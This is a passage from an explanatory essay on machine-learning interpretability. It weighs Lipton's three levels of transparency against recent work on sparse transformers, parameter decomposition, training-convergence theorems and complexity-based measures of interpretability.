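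Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the remaining weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. To check a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A good rule had to restore at least 75% of the weight's effect, while its opposite could restore at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text and work on text the language model hadn't seen.

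In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights passed the strictest version of this test. One weight with a good rule matters when the current word is "import" or "from", which are commands in the programming language Python. In Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, only 0.4% passed. The exact rates depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the sparse models did better with all four that the researchers tried. Some weights may have a meaning that the rules couldn't express, since the rules were short programs that mostly looked at one or two neighbouring words.

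The result is still far from decomposability. About 85% of the sampled weights have no reliable description, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Lipton's definition also requires an explanation of the calculation.

### Splitting up the parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to find better parts in a network that nobody had trained to be sparse. Their network was a language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its layers use grids of weights, called matrices, to turn incoming activity into outgoing activity. The researchers approximated each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

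W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects a pattern v in the incoming activity and responds by adding a pattern u to the outgoing activity. A matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so the method searches for a split in which the model needs as few pieces as possible for any given word.

The search produced about 10,000 pieces that the model uses, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it" and another to forms of "to be", and together they help the model detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair works across several attention heads to direct attention to the words just before the current one. When the researchers removed this pair's contribution, all the heads that had attended at least moderately to recent words stopped doing so. Anyone who studied those heads separately would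 have seen only parts of this mechanism.

The pieces recover more of the model's behaviour when more of them are switched on. With all of them on, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. With only the pieces that the method marked as needed at each position, it performed as well as the original had after between 8% and 12%. The second result matters more for understanding, because a person would want to explain a prediction with 205 pieces rather than 10,000.

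None of this work depends on Lipton's vocabulary, but its goal of finding parts with an intuitive explanation is recognisably the same as his. Billa and colleagues use his term directly, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't cite him, and Bushnaq and colleagues use "decomposition" to mean splitting up a network, whether or not the results make sense to anyone.

There may be no single correct list of parts. With sparse autoencoders, allowing more candidate patterns tends to split broad patterns into narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They suggest judging a decomposition by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does, much as biologists study both organs and cells without calling either the true level. Bushnaq and colleagues have some evidence that their method is less arbitrary.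 When they varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by the count used in this test. Another method could still find a different and equally stable set of parts.

### Whether the parts add up

Researchers could find a clear meaning for every part of a network and still not understand the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that if researchers divide a model in the wrong way, even perfect descriptions of the parts won't together explain the whole.

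The objection is weakest against linear and additive models, because their parts combine by addition. Even so, some questions about the whole model remain hard to answer. Someone who understands all 10,000 weights in the large diabetes score may not be able to tell whether it tends to give older patients higher scores, since age could be correlated with hundreds of other features. To find out, they would need patient data as well as the model.

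In a neural network, the effect of one part often depends on the others. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so the pair looks irrelevant, even though removing only one would shift the output by 5. If a list of important parts left out both, the parts on it would still produce exactly the same prediction, but the list would give a false account of how the model made it.

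Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate part for every training example, each built to give the right output for that example alone. These parts would reproduce the model's behaviour on all the training data, but they would be a lookup table and explain nothing about how the model works. To rule this out, the researchers require that the parts marked as unneeded for a prediction can be removed in any combination without changing the output. If that holds, people can merge the explanations of two predictions, because the parts needed for one don't disturb the other. In principle, they could keep merging explanations until they covered the whole model.

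Their decomposition meets this requirement only in part. The researchers searched for the combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal would do the most damage. After 20 search steps, the model's predictions differed moderately from the original's, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 320 steps, the difference was 40. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since the search can exploit faint interference that would almost never matter in practice, but the researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They also say they haven't yet explained how the parts interact where the network applies its non-linear functions.

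Gauderis and colleagues propose a stricter standard that requires someone to be able to rebuild each part's function from its explanation, to within a chosen tolerance. This excludes empty explanations, such as calling a part "a mathematical function". Combining the rebuilt parts must reproduce the whole model if each part is exact, but small errors in approximate parts can grow from layer to layer, so the combined model must then be tested separately.

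## Algorithmic transparency, and whether the three levels form a ladder

Lipton's third level concerns the learning algorithm, not the model it produces. His example is again the linear model. People understand the shape of its error surface, which is the training error as a function of the parameters. They can also prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets.

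### Why least squares has one answer

The contractor who charged 350 dollars for three hours and 250 for two is enough to show the idea. If w is the hourly rate and b is the fixed charge, the total squared error is

E(w, b) = (3w + b − 350)² + (2w + b − 250)².

Plotted over all values of w and b, this is a bowl. The square of a linear expression never curves downwards, and neither does a sum of such squares, so the surface has no separate dips where training could get stuck. Any method that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps ends up at w = 100 and b = 50. With more features, the bottom of the bowl is where the slope is zero in every direction, which gives

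XᵀXw = Xᵀy.

Each row of X holds the features of one example, y lists the labels and w lists the weights. The equation has exactly one solution if no feature, counting the constant as one, is an exact linear combination of the others.

Lipton doesn't mention that condition, but real data can violate it. Suppose the hours appear in two identical columns, one from a timesheet and one from an invoice. Then only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 100 and 0 fit the bills perfectly, as do 50 and 50, 1,000 and −900, and infinitely many other pairs. The bowl becomes a trough with a flat floor, so where training stops depends on where it started. The choice of pair affects predictions once the columns differ. If someone leaves the invoice hours at zero for a three-hour job, the first pair predicts a bill of $350, the second $200 and the third $3,050.

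A ridge penalty gives training a single best answer again. It adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the error, where λ is a positive number the developer chooses, and for any given total of the two weights, this penalty is smallest when they are equal. The model fits the data slightly less well as a result. With λ = 0.25 and no penalty on the constant, the weights are 40 each and the constant is 100, so the model predicts 340 and 260 dollars for the original jobs.

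### What the guarantee is good for

In the later versions of his paper, Lipton adds that such a proof may give some confidence in a system that retrains automatically on new data. If the clinic refits its diabetes score every night, nobody has to check whether the last run got stuck or had an unlucky start, and any change in the weights must come from the records.

The guarantee doesn't make the model sound. All the flu regressions in the vaccination example had unique solutions, including the one that gave vaccination a weight of +7.2. Lipton describes a more serious case, from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept the risk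 low. A proof that training had found the best fit would not have revealed this problem, because the best fit to those records includes the pattern.

### What theory can guarantee for neural networks

In 2016 Lipton wrote that the methods for training neural networks were powerful, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on new problems. A network's error surface can have many low points, unlike a bowl.

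Even a very small network does not have a unique set of best weights. Suppose the hidden units in the network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output use tanh, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The output stays the same if the three units are reordered together with their weights, or if the sign of every weight into and out of a unit is reversed, along with that unit's constant. Each solution therefore normally has 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions. Adding a ridge penalty doesn't make the solution unique, because all 48 versions have the same sum of squared weights. Requiring training to always produce the same predictions would be more reasonable, but two networks can also fit the training data equally well and make different predictions elsewhere.

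Since 2018, researchers have proved that training very wide networks can converge to zero error. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK Regime* (Wang, 2026) says that these proofs typically need very small steps and parameters that stay close to their starting values, so the networks behave much like linear models.

Wang's own theorem does not require training to stay close to its starting point, and it covers many kinds of network, including a common form of transformer, the design behind current language models. From almost every starting point, ordinary gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where the error surface is nearly flat. The main drawback is the width the theorem assumes. Wang's sufficient condition for transformers is that one layer has more hidden units than the number of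 training examples times the number of outputs. For a million examples with ten outputs each, that is more than ten million units, though Wang notes that the condition may be stricter than necessary.

The error can still be large where the slope is nearly zero. Wang's inequality allows a remaining error of up to Nε²/2μ, where N is the number of examples, ε is the slope at which the guarantee stops, and μ measures how freely the parameters can adjust the outputs for different examples. μ stays positive throughout training, but it can shrink, which weakens the bound.

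Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, bound the training error itself. They study an idealised form of training that adds random noise to every change in the network's parameters, and prove that the average error falls exponentially to a floor above zero. Wider networks and less noise can make this floor arbitrarily low. With n training examples, the required width grows roughly as n² for networks with one hidden layer and n³ for deeper ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 examples would require layers of a million or a billion units, respectively. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that training an idealised, infinitely large transformer converges exponentially, provided that a matrix-like object that governs the speed of learning stays well-behaved during training.

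None of these theorems implies good predictions on new data. Tsipory and colleagues explain why guaranteeing that would require assumptions about the labels. Their theorem allows any labels of limited size, even random ones. Harel and colleagues had already shown that, at higher noise levels than this theorem uses, the error on new data stays close to the training error once there are enough examples. If training also reached a low error for any labels at those noise levels, networks could predict coin flips, which is impossible.

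Linear regression can also fit random labels if it has enough features. Lipton's contrast is therefore fair if "work on new problems" means that training will find the best fit, but not if it means that the predictions will be good, because a least-squares proof doesn't ensure that either. Since 2016, theorists have shown that training can also find the best fit for neural networks much wider than their training sets would normally justify, but they haven't shown that this fit is unique, as Lipton said it is for linear models.

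### From training to prediction

Other authors have since applied the term to how a model makes predictions rather than how it is trained. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, give a similar definition. They count nearest-neighbour classification as algorithmically transparent because "the procedure is clear": find the most similar past case and copy its class. Billa and colleagues use the term the same way in their January 2026 benchmark, and count naive Bayes as algorithmically transparent. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent.

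Nearest neighbours would pass Lipton's test too, since its training consists of storing the examples. Neural networks are harder to classify under the newer definition, because a network also follows a clear procedure, layer by layer, when it makes a prediction. Belle and Papantonis still exclude networks because, they say, the loss function is elusive and training can only approximate a solution. They are therefore judging networks by how they are trained, although they judge nearest neighbours by how it predicts. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also keep Lipton's remark about error surfaces next to their new definition. They add that mathematical analysis must be able to explore the model fully, which might rule out large networks, but they don't specify how much analysis is enough.

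Simulatability and decomposability already covered the path from input to output, so the change leaves no term for understanding the training process. If the clinic's score came from a trial-and-error script that nobody understands, the score fails Lipton's third test but passes the later one.

Journalists and lawyers use "algorithmic transparency" in another sense, to mean telling the people who use, regulate or are affected by an algorithm how it reaches its decisions. The EU's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency takes its name from this sense. Disclosure is independent of Lipton's third level. A least-squares model meets that level even if a company keeps its formula secret, and a laboratory can publish all of a neural network's weights and training code without anyone being able to prove what solution the training will reach.

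### Are the levels nested?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues present the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's 2016 text gives this some support because it introduces decomposability as a "less strict" notion than simulatability, a phrase he later removed. But his definitions don't support nesting in any version of the paper, as the first two models in this table show.

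| Model | Simulatable? | Decomposable? | Algorithmically transparent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output | Yes, in a few minutes | Usually not, because the hidden units have no given meaning | No |
| Least-squares model with five anonymous features | Yes | No | Yes, if no feature is a combination of the others |
| Ridge regression with 10,000 named features | No, at about 28 hours per prediction | Yes, though correlated features make the weights hard to interpret | Yes |

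The network is simulatable but neither decomposable nor algorithmically transparent. Recent theory doesn't make it algorithmically transparent, because three hidden units would satisfy Wang's width condition for at most two training examples. Cases like the ridge regression make a ladder look plausible, because it became too large to simulate but remained decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

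Decision trees are another case where the three levels don't form a ladder. A small tree with familiar features is simulatable and decomposable, but the usual training algorithms choose one test at a time by a rule of thumb, and Billa and colleagues note that the resulting tree can be worse or larger than necessary. They also tested a method that searches for a provably optimal tree. It produced smaller trees but took up to 100 times as long to train. Two trees can therefore look equally clear to a reader even though only one is guaranteed to be optimal.

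Under the later definition, only one verdict in the table changes. If the rule applies to networks as it does to nearest neighbours, the small network becomes algorithmically transparent, because anyone who can work through it understands how it gets from input to output. The model with anonymous features would still break the nesting, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also changed the first level. In their overview of model types, a linear model counts as simulatable only if its features are "human readable", which makes meaningful inputs part of the definition. With both changes, the nesting follows more or less automatically from the survey's definitions, so it does not show that Lipton's own levels are nested.

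In the survey's overview, algorithmic transparency is also what remains when a model has lost the other two. A decision tree starts out simulatable, becomes merely decomposable as it grows, and is only algorithmically transparent once it is larger still and its features are complex. This is a reasonable scale of how hard a model is to read, but it doesn't capture cases where a model is readable and nobody understands the training process that produced it.

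### Linear models against deep networks

Because the three levels don't form a ladder, they provide no single scale for ranking linear models above neural networks. Lipton accepts that linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they can lose simulatability when they have too many features and decomposability when those features are too heavily engineered. He adds that developers choosing between the two must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability, because deep networks can use raw inputs. This trade-off is less even than it sounds, since raw inputs alone don't make a network decomposable.

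Lipton also considers deep networks better for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualise or use to find similar cases. He says linear models seem to have a better record in studying the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues seem to reach the opposite verdict, that linear and logistic regression clearly meet all three levels. A page later they add that a linear model keeps simulatability and decomposability only if its size is limited and its users understand the variables. They thereby concede most of Lipton's argument, but they still judge the whole type of model first and treat the failures as exceptions.

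### A reply from complexity theory

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, defend the familiar claim in a different way. They call one type of model more interpretable than another if it is easier for a computer to answer certain questions about the first type's decisions.

Their models take yes-or-no features and give yes-or-no answers. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 4 points for owning a home, 3 for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 5. An applicant with only a home and a job scores 7. The researchers' questions would be:

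- What is the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the decision? Here it is one, since without the home the score is 3.
- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Here it is the home and the job together.
- Does a given set of features guarantee the decision? The home alone doesn't, because it is worth only 4 points.
- If some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases would the model approve? Of the eight possible applicants who own a home, it approves seven.

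The table shows how difficult each question is in the worst case. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists believe that no method can solve "hard" problems this quickly, and that "harder" problems are more difficult still. The labels in brackets are the formal complexity classes. Decision diagrams generalise decision trees.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
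|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Check a given set | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Count approved cases | Hard (#P-complete) | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) |

With a linear model, a program can answer the first three questions by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the decision. Neural networks are difficult because a single unit can compute "not" or "and", so networks can imitate any logical circuit. A method that answers a question for all networks must therefore also answer it for all circuits.

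The exception is counting, for which linear models fall into the same class as networks. Still, a program can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. The researchers also prove, under further assumptions, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in their sense than networks with 36.

These results give a theoretical reason to prefer linear models, the general kind of reason Lipton said he lacked. They don't refute him, because the questions are post-hoc and a computer answers them. A program could quickly find the smallest guaranteeing set for a linear model with 10,000 anonymous features, but the answer might be "features 17 and 302", and no person could check it by hand in a reasonable time. The results also compare the worst cases of whole model types, so they don't show that a particular small network is harder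 to explain than a particular huge linear model. Barceló and colleagues don't present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the questions.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, looked for the smallest set of features that settles the decision for every possible case, instead of for one. Finding this set is harder than finding the set for one case in linear models, but easier in decision trees and neural networks. In the lending example, two features settle the decision for the applicant with a home and a job, but all four are needed to settle it for everyone, since even the guarantor's single point can change the decision for an applicant who has only a home. With hundreds of features, checking whether a small weight can ever change the decision means searching for a combination of the other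 features whose total falls just short of the threshold. For a decision tree, a program can find the smallest set for all cases in polynomial time.
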